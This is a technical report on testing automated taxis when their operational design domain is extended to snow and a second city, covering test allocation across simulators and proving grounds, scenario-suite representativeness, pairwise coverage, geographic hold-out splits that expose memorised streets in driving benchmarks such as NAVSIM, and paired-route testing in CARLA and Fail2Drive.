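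Some old tests also need a new expected result. ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including whether the system refuses to start in conditions it was not designed for. Under the present approval, a taxi passes the boundary test if it pulls over when rain turns to snow. After the extension, it should keep driving, so a developer that reran the old test unchanged would count the correct behaviour as a failure. The evaluator also needs a new boundary test in which the snowfall exceeds the agreed rate.

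### Choosing where to run each test

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, propose a way to match tests to places automatically. They describe each test and each test environment in the same format, which consists of the ODD entries plus four ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- how well the environment protects people from harm during the test
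- how complex a test it can handle
- how closely it reproduces the real world
- how closely the system in the test matches the one that will go into production

A program then checks whether an environment meets each of the test's requirements. Simulators usually rate high on protection and lower on realism. Proving grounds are the reverse, because they use real vehicles, which can hit people. Setups that connect real hardware to a simulated world protect people well and use a realistic system, but the simulated surroundings are usually less realistic.

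The paper's case study is a truck that reverses automatically to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The function operates in daytime, so low sun can shine into the camera and hide a person. The CARLA simulator does not reproduce glare reliably, although a simple list of features would suggest that it can run these tests because it lets testers set the sun's position. Skoglund and colleagues therefore lowered its rating for the realism of the tested system from 2 to 1 when the sun is at most 10° above the horizon and within 10° of a certain compass direction. The program then rejected CARLA for the glare test and accepted a scale-model truck with real hardware.

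A simulator may have a setting for snowfall without reproducing how flakes scatter a laser beam or how tyres grip packed snow. It might still be the best place to test whether an automated taxi slows down near a snowbank that could hide a child, because testing this with a real child would be too dangerous.

The method depends on people knowing where each environment is unrealistic. The program would have sent the glare test to CARLA if nobody had written the exception. The ratings are also coarse, and the method leaves out cost and scheduling. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that, for numbers, the program checks only that the test's value is no higher than the environment's. The program would therefore accept a track with a stated maximum of 30 °C for a test at −15 °C, even if it never freezes there.

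### Why frequencies are needed

A list of conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs. The ISO standard treats all attributes as equally important. So does its predecessor from Britain's standards body, Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, though the predecessor adds that environmental conditions tend to be among the biggest obstacles to deployment. The evaluator therefore has to add the frequencies, which affect both the overall risk and how much testing each condition deserves.

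The description needs to include how often attributes occur together, because their separate frequencies don't determine this. Suppose 30% of winter scenarios have snow and 40% are in the dark. If snow and darkness were unrelated, 12% would have both, but the true share could be anything from 0%, if it snowed only by day, to 30%, if it snowed only at night.

Evaluators can then ask how well a scenario suite, meaning the set of scenarios used for testing, represents the TOD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, sort scenarios into categories, one for each combination of conditions. They compare the share πₖ of the suite in category k with the share θₖ of the TOD in that category:

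D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

D equals the fraction of the suite that would have to move to other categories to match the TOD. It is 0 if the shares all match and 1 if the suite and the TOD have no category in common.

Nobody knows θₖ exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate it by combining a prior guess with observations:

θₖ ≈ (n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

Here yₖ is the guessed share, cₖ is how many of the n observed scenarios fell in category k, and n₀ is the number of observations the guess counts as. The guess can come from weather archives, traffic surveys or experts. Since it is hard to say how much to trust the guess, the method uses a range for n₀, which gives a range for D.

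For example, the taxi operator's test suite is 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow. Weather archives suggest a winter mix of 50% dry, 20% rain and 30% snow. Human drivers then record 40 winter scenarios, of which 16 are dry, 4 rainy and 20 snowy. If the operator counts the archives as 10 observations, the estimated share of snow is (10 × 0.3 + 20) / 50 = 46%, and D is 0.36. If it counts them as 40, the share of snow is 40% and D is 0.30. Either way, about a third of the suite is in the wrong category, and the operator needs more snow scenarios. If D had ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, the operator would need more observations before deciding whether to change the suite.

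The observations have to come from the conditions where the system will drive. If an evaluator used the suite's own counts for cₖ, D would be close to zero even if the suite was unrepresentative. The numerical example in the paper appears to do this, so its very small distances don't indicate what a real suite would score. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a suite and an estimate of the TOD often come from the same limited recordings, which can hide biases common to both. They also count only conditions inside the ODD. For an extension, that has to mean the proposed ODD, because the calculation would otherwise exclude snow.

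A small D does not guarantee a good suite, because leaving out a rare condition barely changes D. If 0.1% of scenarios in the TOD involve a snowplough reversing and the suite has none, the omission adds at most 0.001 to D. Developers also have good reason to include dangerous conditions more often than they occur in the TOD, which increases D. The evaluator can correct for this difference in frequency by reweighting the results, but can't correct for a category that the suite leaves out.

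### How many combinations snow adds

The evaluator has to count the categories to see which ones a suite leaves out. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* represents a domain as all combinations of its attributes' values, with the ODD as a subset. The number of combinations is therefore the number of values for each attribute, multiplied together.

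Suppose the taxi's present ODD has five attributes with two values each: weather (dry or rain), location (mid-street or junction), light (day or night), traffic (light or heavy) and speed (up to 30 km/h or above). That makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Adding snow as a third weather value makes 3 × 2⁴ = 48. Adding the city as a sixth attribute, with two values, doubles this to 96. The present approval covers 32 of these. Real descriptions are far larger. Skoglund and colleagues' template has about 300 configurable elements, which would make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations even with two values each.

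A common solution is pairwise testing, in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. For the 48 combinations in the first city, six tests are enough:

| Weather | Location | Light | Traffic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Mid-street | Day | Light | Above 30 |
| Dry | Junction | Night | Heavy | Up to 30 |
| Rain | Mid-street | Day | Heavy | Up to 30 |
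| Rain | Junction | Night | Light | Above 30 |
| Snow | Mid-street | Night | Light | Up to 30 |
| Snow | Junction | Day | Heavy | Above 30 |

These six tests include snow at a junction, snow at night and a junction at night, but not a snowy junction at night. If the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian only when all three conditions occur together, the tests will not reveal the failure. Snow can occur with 24 pairs of values of the other attributes, and the two snow tests cover 12. An evaluator can instead require the tests to cover every combination of three values, but this takes more tests.

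*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This is encouraging, but the figure is for software in general and includes combinations larger than pairs. A learned driving model may also respond to details that the attributes used to describe the conditions leave out.

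*ComOpT* (2021) is a tool that picks each new test scenario to cover as many untested combinations as possible. After a sunny drive along a straight road, it proposes a rainy U-turn at a T-junction, which covers three new pairs. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores a test suite by a weighted average of the share of single values it covers and the share of selected pairs it covers. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from interactions between the surroundings and road users' behaviour.

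Each row of the table describes a type of test, so the tester still has to choose exact values for the snowfall rate and for each car's speed and position. Even tests that cover every pair may therefore use only one snowfall rate and one kind of junction. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that draws such values at random, often according to how common they are in real traffic, and then groups the results to find representative dangerous cases.

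### Changes that no vocabulary names

A comparison of ODDs can easily miss local driving habits, because ISO puts the behaviour of road users in the scenarios rather than in the ODD. For example, drivers in the second city might routinely turn left just before the oncoming traffic starts to move, but the ODD entries for cars, junctions and traffic lights would be the same in both cities.

A description of the conditions can also omit changes in how objects look, since a parked car under 20 cm of snow is still described as a parked car. ASAM's concept paper calls for an ODD to specify what is inside and outside it for every attribute in the chosen vocabulary, but not for the list of attributes to be complete.

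People who know the place can help identify missing attributes. Fraunhofer IESE offers to interview experts when a standard vocabulary doesn't fit an environment. The taxi operator could talk to tram drivers, snowplough crews and driving instructors in the second city.

An evaluator can also check whether the vocabulary for describing conditions lacks something by comparing recordings from the two cities that have the same entries. For example, human drivers could record daytime junctions with light traffic in both cities, and the evaluator could measure how small a gap drivers accept when turning, or how often people cross the road away from the crossings. A clear difference between the cities would mean that the vocabulary lacks something. The evaluator could also use a program to tell the two cities' images apart, but it might succeed because of the street lamps, which probably don't matter.

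The system's mistakes can also help describe what changed. If it makes many more errors in one city than in the other under the same entries, someone should look at what those errors have in common. Salvi, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Society, proposes a method that finds the conditions in which a driving feature meets its requirements and helps write them up as ODD rules, including after deployment. He tried it on a lane-change assistant. The method describes conditions in terms people can understand, so it presumably needs someone to supply the right terms.

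When an evaluator adds an attribute, the old recordings have no labels for it. For example, if the taxi has trouble with snow-covered cars, the operator may want to know how it handled cars under tarpaulins in the first city. Nobody will have labelled the tarpaulins, so someone has to go through the old footage and label them before the operator can use those results.

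## Testing at places the system has never seen

New streets are the easiest change to test in advance, because the operator can treat part of the first city as new. In a hold-out test, developers remove every recording of one district from the training data, retrain the model and test it in that district. This gives an estimate of zero-shot performance before anyone pays to collect data in the second city.

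A low score in the held-out district means little by itself, because the district may be difficult for any model. Suppose the model scores 90 out of 100 in the rest of the city and 80 in the district, which has several roundabouts. If a second model, trained in the same way but with recordings from the district, scores 82 there, unfamiliarity accounts for only 2 points. The evaluator therefore needs both models and has to test them on the same scenes, which neither has met in training:

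gap = score with the place in training − score without it

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a study of planners in unseen regions, shows why a planner's error in an unseen place should be compared with the error of a planner trained there. The researchers left each of four cities out of training in turn. The planner's paths were off sideways by an average of 5.6 metres in Singapore when Singapore was left out, and by 1.6 metres in Boston when Boston was left out. Singapore is the only one of the four cities that drives on the left, but leaving it out of training explains little of the larger error, because versions trained with Singapore data were still off by 5.1 to 5.6 metres there. The error may have stayed high because only about 9,000 of the 67,000 scenes came from Singapore.

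### Memorized maps

Most driving benchmarks test systems at places that also appear in the training set. Their makers put each recorded drive in either the training set or the test set, but the recording cars pass along the same streets on many drives.

Researchers first showed how much this matters in online mapping, where a model draws the lanes and road edges around the car from its sensor data. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that 84% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set also occurred in its training set. For Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, the figure was 54%. The paper notes that this overlap may be harmless for detecting cars, because the cars change between visits. The road stays the same, however, so a model can recognise the street and reproduce the map it learned. With a geographic split, in which the test locations don't appear in the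 training data, mapping accuracy on nuScenes fell by about half.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined the same problem in more detail in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. On nuScenes, the accuracy of the best camera-based model fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 when it was tested at places absent from its training data. On Argoverse 2, which covers about three times the area, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Training this model on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised accuracy by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the geographic one. A taxi operator that keeps adding footage of the streets it already serves could likewise see its test scores rise while its system barely improves on new ones.

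Geographic splits have since become more common in mapping research, and *MapLightning* (2026), a mapping model, uses the split from Lilja and colleagues by default. End-to-end driving benchmarks kept splits in which training and test locations overlap. These benchmarks score only the planned path, and it was less obvious that memorizing a street would help a system plan one.

### The PDM score

The most common of these benchmarks is NAVSIM, which uses recordings from Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, describe the first version, NAVSIMv1. The model receives the sensor data and the car's own motion at one moment and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while everyone else moves as recorded. The result is the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called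 the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
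- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car, continuing straight on at its current speed, would at any point be too close in time to a collision, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

A safe and comfortable plan that covers 80% of the possible distance scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 91.7. If the same plan puts a wheel over the edge of the road, it scores 0. The average over many scenes therefore depends heavily on how many score 0. If successful scenes average 92, five more failures per hundred scenes lower the overall average by 4.6 points.

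Dauner and colleagues removed easy scenes, in which holding speed and direction earned a PDM score above 80, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. In the remaining scenes, holding speed and direction scores 22 and the human drivers score 95. Because of this selection, a PDM score does not translate directly into a rate of failures on the road.

### How much familiar places are worth

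*Don't Test Where You Trained*, a November 2026 paper by Poh, Rösch and Stiller, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1 lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The remaining scenes are too few to form a test set, so the researchers assigned whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing. This geographic split reduces the overlap to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in every set.

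They trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, and Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. Both learn to draw a map of the surroundings as a side task. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third model, DrivoR, which has no map task. It compresses the camera images into a short summary, proposes several paths and picks the one it scores highest. The fourth is a sensor-free network like the one that did well on nuScenes. It serves as a control because it can't recognise a place.

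The usual way to compare splits is to test each model on the test set of its own split. Poh and colleagues did this, then also tested both versions of each model on the same 7,941 scenes. Each of these scenes is in at least one split's test set and in neither split's training set.

| Model | Own test set: original → geographic | Change | Same scenes: original → geographic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
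| DiffusionDrive | 87.7 → 85.6 | −2.1 | 87.5 → 81.4 | −6.1 |
| LTF | 80.7 → 80.4 | −0.3 | 81.0 → 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 → 91.7 | −1.4 | 93.2 → 89.7 | −3.4 |
| No sensors | 64.9 → 67.2 | +2.3 | 64.3 → 62.8 | −1.5 |

Testing each model on its own test set hides most of the loss. LTF's drop shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.3, and an evaluator who saw only the smaller number would conclude that LTF drives equally well on new streets. The drop shrinks apparently because the geographic split's test set is easier. The sensor-free network improved by 2.3 points on its own test set, although it can't have learned anything about the places. The two test sets have different mixes of cities, with Las Vegas making up 56% of one and 34% of the other.

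On the same scenes, the sensor-free network lost 1.5 points. This roughly estimates how much the different mix of training data lowers the score of a model that can't recognise places. The other models lost two to four times as much.

To check that familiarity caused the rest, Poh and colleagues divided the scenes by whether a training drive of the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. At the 6,769 places where one had, the gap was 6.9 points for DiffusionDrive, 5.0 for LTF and 4.0 for DrivoR. At the other 1,172 places, DiffusionDrive and DrivoR did about equally well whichever split they had trained on, with gaps of 0.7 and 0.3. LTF did 2.8 points better there when trained on the geographic split, though this result came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Training on the original split had therefore improved the models' driving only on the streets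 covered in that training.

Nearly two thirds of the places without a training drive are in Singapore and only 41 scenes are in Las Vegas, so the result is only weak evidence about Las Vegas. The pattern held for all three models within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, except that the difference for DrivoR in Boston was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times each on each split, and the pattern also held for every pairing of those runs. They trained DrivoR only once per split.

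Most of the loss came from scenes that failed completely. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Some of these failures are small errors that cause a large drop in score. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and LTF planned paths a few decimetres further left without the familiar training data, and their scores fell from 98 to 0. But the largest part of DiffusionDrive's loss, 2.7 of 6.0 points, came from leaving the road by half a metre or more. DrivoR's loss came mainly from leaving the road by smaller distances.

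The maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF produce provide more direct evidence of memorization. About 65% of the mapped area is out of view, meaning outside the camera images or hidden behind something. When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 out of view and 0.66 in view for overlap between the predicted and real road, where 1 is a perfect match. When trained on the geographic split, it scored 0.48 out of view and 0.54 in view. A model can partly infer how a road continues, which is presumably how it still reached 0.48, but it can't predict a side street that nothing in the images indicates. The gap in driving scores remained after the map task was removed from training, so the models seem to memorize places even without that task.

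SparseDrive's mapping accuracy on nuScenes fell by 59% with a geographic split. Its average planning error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. The comparison does not use the same scenes for both versions, a weakness that Poh and colleagues exposed in NAVSIM. SparseDrive also became worse at detecting objects, which suggests that the scenes or the training mix account for part of the change.

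The original split is still useful. A taxi approved for one city will drive every day on streets from its training data, so a test on those streets is a fair test of that service, at least until roadworks change them. The scores are misleading when used to predict how the system will drive in a second city.

### Driving without seeing the traffic

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) examined the benchmarks in a different way, by replacing DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored summaries of what earlier cars had seen within 20 metres of the same spot. The modified model still receives the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. The summaries can indicate that there is a crossing ahead or that the street is usually busy, but the model has no view of the cars and pedestrians there now.

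On NAVSIMv1 this model scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories. Löwens and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the test lasting only four seconds. If the human driver had already started to brake for a red light, the car's initial motion shows it, and a model with information about the junction ahead can keep braking. The model also drove more cautiously where traffic was likely, which avoids most problems in such a short time. The second version of NAVSIM gave a similar result, 45.0 compared with 46.7.

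Bench2Drive was much harder to drive from memory. Its 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator are built around encounters such as a car cutting in, and each begins with the car standing still. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for errors. The model with memories scored 34.7 and completed 9.5% of the routes without a serious error, while the model with cameras scored 61.0 and completed 30.5%. A long test can still be undemanding. In HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the routes were mostly straight, and the two models scored 32.2 and 36.4.

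The audit shows how little NAVSIM requires a model to react to traffic. It doesn't show that ordinary DrivoR has memorized the test streets, since its cameras capture the road layout. Löwens and colleagues tested for memorization by training DrivoR without Pittsburgh and then evaluating it on the Pittsburgh scenes of NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two of CARLA's towns from the Bench2Drive training data, and the driving score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorized geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's scores.

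### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two models lost 10.8 and 10.6 points there, but less than one point in the other cities. The sensor-free network lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so roughly 7 points of the two models' loss can be attributed to the places themselves.

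The two tests differ in several ways at once:

| | Löwens and colleagues | Poh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DrivoR | DiffusionDrive, LTF |
| Training data kept | About 80% | 91% |
| Test scenes | Recorded and re-rendered | Recorded only |
| Other vehicles | React to the car | Move as recorded |
| NAVSIMv1 score | Not tested | 85.8 → 75.0 and 79.4 → 68.8 |
| NAVSIMv2 score | 39.0 → 42.7 | 68.3 → 48.9 and 62.3 → 46.4 |

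*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces NAVSIMv2, the second version of NAVSIM, designed to test whether a model can recover after straying from the human driver's path. The model first plans from a recorded scene. It then plans again from re-rendered scenes, which are artificial camera views of the situation four seconds later, at positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The views closest to the end of the model's first plan count most. Each plan receives an extended PDM score, which adds penalties for running red lights and driving in the wrong direction, among other things. The combined score is the product of the scores from the recorded and re-rendered scenes, so 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54.

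This multiplication could hide a loss. If a scene scores zero on the re-rendered views, its total is zero regardless of its score on the recorded part, and most models do poorly on the re-rendered views. Cao and colleagues found that artificial images of the recorded position lowered LTF's score only from 62.3 to 61.0, but starting from the shifted positions lowered it to 44.2. The extended score alone does not explain the disagreement, because DiffusionDrive and LTF lost 19.4 and 15.9 points on it when Poh and colleagues used only the recorded scenes.

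Another possibility is that DrivoR depends less on familiar places than the other two models. It lost the least on the geographic split, but it still lost 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places that a training drive had passed. It would probably also lose points on recorded Pittsburgh scenes if all of Pittsburgh were left out of training, but neither team reports that result.

Chance may also have affected the results. Löwens and colleagues give one score for each version of DrivoR, with no margin of error. The recorded part of the NAVSIMv2 test includes 174 Pittsburgh scenes from only 19 drives. In the repetition, the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss in Pittsburgh ran from 12 to 29 points. With so few drives, a rise of 3.7 points is weak evidence that leaving Pittsburgh out of training helped. The teams' training sets may also have differed, since both teams say they removed all of Pittsburgh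 but report keeping different shares of the data.

Training DrivoR several times with Pittsburgh and several times without it, and reporting its scores on the recorded and re-rendered scenes separately, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until someone does this, we won't know whether training in a place helps a model drive there once it has left the recorded path, a situation closer to real driving.

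The two conclusions conflict less than the numbers do. If DrivoR scores 93 on the original split and loses only 3.4 points without familiar places, memorization is not the main source of its score, as Löwens and colleagues say. But for someone deciding whether to expand to a second city, the doubling of complete failures matters more than a score of about 90.

### Running a sound hold-out test

For the taxi service, a hold-out test that avoids these problems could go as follows:

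1. Choose a region that matches the claim. A claim about new districts calls for holding out districts, and a claim about new cities for holding out a whole city. *CityGen* (2026), a method for generating training images, does this with nuScenes. Its researchers train on Singapore, test on Boston and compare the result with a model trained on both.
2. Remove all data from that region, including any used to pretrain parts of the model and any stored maps. Then measure how many test scenes still lie near a training scene. In NAVSIMv1 the advantage of a familiar place had disappeared 5 metres from the nearest training drive, but a wider margin is safer because cameras see much further.
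3. Train a comparison model that has seen the region on other drives. Give both models the same amount of data and the same training procedure, and train each several times.
4. Test both on the same scenes, along with a model that has no sensors.
5. Count complete failures as well as averaging the scores. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole drives, because scenes from one drive resemble each other.
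6. Repeat the test with other regions. At places that a training drive had passed, DiffusionDrive's gap was 16.1 points in Pittsburgh and 3.7 in Boston, so one region can give a very misleading answer.
7. Run at least part of the test in closed loop with traffic that requires a reaction. Löwens and colleagues' audit implies that a geographic split of NAVSIM mostly tests whether a model can read an unfamiliar road, and much less whether it can deal with the people on it.

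Training several models is expensive, so a company may prefer to use smaller ones for the hold-out test. Even if the test uses full-size models, developers will normally train the final version on all their data, so the model that carries passengers will be different from the one tested. The test therefore measures how well the training procedure works in new places. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers showed that two models from the same procedure can behave differently in new conditions, so the final version still needs its own test in the second city.

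New streets in a known city are also only mildly new, because they have the same traffic lights, road markings and laws as the training streets, and mostly the same drivers. Lilja and colleagues also tested mapping models on larger changes of place. On nuScenes, they held out whole districts of Singapore but kept Boston and the rest of Singapore in the training data. The best camera-based model's accuracy averaged 21.4 in this test, down from an already reduced 26.2 on the first geographic split. On Argoverse 2, they held out entire cities, and the same model's accuracy fell from 55.2 to 45.5, although all of that dataset's cities are in the United States. A change of country can add more differences. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that, before any adaptation, a version of SparseDrive trained only in Boston had planning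 errors of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. That comparison also lacks a model trained in both places, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because Singapore was unfamiliar and how much because its districts were harder to drive in.

A geographic split can't test how the model handles snow if every recording is from dry or rainy days. The operator could hold out heavy rain instead, which would test how the model handles unfamiliar images but not packed snow under the tyres. Once the operator has some snowy recordings, it should hold out places and weather together, because a model that has seen a street in summer may still locate the kerb when snow covers it, an advantage it will not have in the second city.

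## Testing one change at a time in simulation

A held-out district differs from the training districts in many ways, so a low score there doesn't show which difference caused it. In a simulator, an evaluator can change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the system drives the same route twice in the same traffic, and the evaluator changes one feature for the second run. For the taxi service, a pedestrian might step onto a crossing in both runs, with a snowbank beside the crossing only in the second. If the taxi stops in the first run but not in the second, and repeating the pair gives the same result, the snowbank is the cause.

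Testing one change at a time is impossible on a public road because the traffic never repeats itself. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests models that predict what would have happened if a car had driven differently. A real recording contains only one outcome, so the researchers ran each scene three times in the CARLA simulator, changing only the car's action and whether a particular event occurred.

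Pairing also gives more information from a limited number of tests. Suppose a system drives 100 pairs of routes. It succeeds on both routes in 70 pairs, on neither in 15, only on the ordinary route in 12 and only on the altered one in 3. Its success rate is 82% on the ordinary routes and 73% on the altered ones. If the alteration had no effect, each of the 15 pairs with one success would be equally likely to have it on either route, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. If the same two success rates came from 200 unrelated routes, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

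Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A taxi might succeed on 98% of routes on a dry day, 95% on a day with snowbanks and 96% on a dry night. If the two losses added up, it would succeed on 93% at night with snowbanks, but the actual figure could be 70%. To find out, the evaluator has to run all four versions of each route.

### Driving score and success rate

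Most benchmarks in CARLA report two measures. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, define the success rate (SR) as the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time and without an infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. The driving score (DS) gives partial credit. For each route it is

DS = percentage of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …

with one penalty factor p for every infraction, and the benchmark averages this over all routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 with no infractions, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two.

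On a long route, the product of these factors soon falls close to zero. CARLA's official routes were 7 to 10 kilometres long, and in 2024 every system on its leaderboard scored less than 10 out of 100, which made the systems hard to compare. Jia and colleagues instead used routes of about 150 metres, each containing a single scenario, so that a low score can be traced to a particular skill.

Multiplying the penalties also rewarded stopping early. A system that hits one vehicle in every fifth of a route scores 14.4 if it stops after 40% of the route, but only 7.8 if it finishes. Participants discovered this, and in March 2025 CARLA changed the formula for its leaderboard. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* divides the completed percentage by 1 plus the sum of the penalties, and each vehicle collision adds 0.70 to that sum. The same system now scores 16.7 if it stops early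 and 22.2 if it finishes. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable, so an evaluator has to check which one a developer used. Bench2Drive, for example, multiplies the penalties.

### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive*, a benchmark that researchers in Tübingen released in April 2026, applies the paired test to learned driving models. It has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, in a large CARLA town with residential, industrial and rural areas. One route in each pair is a plain road or a standard CARLA scenario, and the other adds or alters something at the same place, with the same traffic. The alterations belong to 17 new classes of scenario in four groups:

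- Robustness: things the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a crowd standing on the pavement.
- Visual changes that affect steering: unfamiliar obstacles to drive around, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
- Visual changes that affect braking: unfamiliar reasons to slow down, such as a deer crossing instead of a pedestrian.
- Behaviour: situations that call for an action rarely shown in training, such as waiting at a blocked road.

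The researchers tested seven learned models and a rule-based expert with three random seeds. The arrows in the table point from the ordinary routes to the altered ones.

| Model | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Relative loss of success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1 → 31.4 | 19.7% | 7.7 |
| UniAD | 6 cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3 → 27.6 | 24.0% | 8.7 |
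| Orion | 6 cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0 → 46.0 | 11.5% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | 6 cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | 19.8% | 14.0 |
| SimLingo | 1 camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | 30.6% | 24.3 |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 22.2% | 17.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0 → 58.0 | 31.8% | 27.0 |
| Expert | Exact simulator data | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0 → 95.3 | 1.8% | 1.7 |

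On average, the learned models lost 22.8% of the success rate they had on the ordinary routes, a drop of 15.0 percentage points.

### Why the gap needs the absolute level beside it

Relative losses make weak models look robust. TCP lost only 0.8% of its driving score and 19.7% of its success rate, whereas SimLingo lost 13.2% and 30.6%. But SimLingo succeeded on 55.0% of the altered routes, compared with 31.4% for TCP. TCP's losses were smaller because it also drove badly on the ordinary routes.

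The problem is worse within the four groups, where some starting values are very low. For these comparisons, Fail2Drive uses the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which stays close to the lower one. UniAD's harmonic mean on the unfamiliar obstacles rose from about 7 to 13. This shows up as an 84% improvement, but UniAD still failed on most of those routes.

TCP's driving score is lower than its success rate, even though every successful route should score 100 by the definitions above. The driving score probably includes a penalty, perhaps for driving too slowly, that doesn't affect the success rate.

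The gap also leaves out any difficulty that both routes of a pair share. Orion's driving score is 77.8 on Bench2Drive but 53.0 on Fail2Drive's ordinary routes. The two sets of routes differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this 24.8-point drop, but it is far larger than the 1.8 points that Orion lost to the alterations. If the taxi operator reported only the effect of adding snowbanks to streets in its second city, it would leave out how well the taxi drives on those streets without snowbanks.

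An evaluator therefore needs the gap to see how sensitive a system is to the change, and the absolute level to judge whether it drives well enough to meet the readiness requirement. A taxi with a large gap may still be safe enough in snow, and one with no gap may be unsafe in both conditions.

### How the models failed

The four strongest models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, coped well with some kinds of change but not others. Their harmonic means fell on average by about 4% in the robustness group and 7% in the braking group, but by 34% in the steering group and 54% in the behaviour group. For example, three of the four stopped as well as before at partly covered stop signs, some of which had snow on them, but SimLingo's violations at these signs rose from 6% to 33% of cases. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

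Small changes to roadworks showed which objects the models depended on. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TF++'s harmonic mean fell from 33 to 0. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large sign, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0, even though PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object and could have steered around the sign. These are examples of the shortcuts described earlier. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) more systematically removes objects from CARLA scenes, one at a time, and measures how PlanT 2.0's driving changes.

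In the fully blocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car has to stop, wait and then drive on. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%. TF++ did best, with a fall of 26.7%, but in one case it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed, leading to a collision that better perception would not have prevented.

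In the most extreme scenario, a wall stands across the road, and in four of five cases it is printed with a full-size photograph of a road. The harmonic means of all the models examined fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. TF++ also failed to react, although its lidar measures distance and should detect the wall whatever is printed on it.

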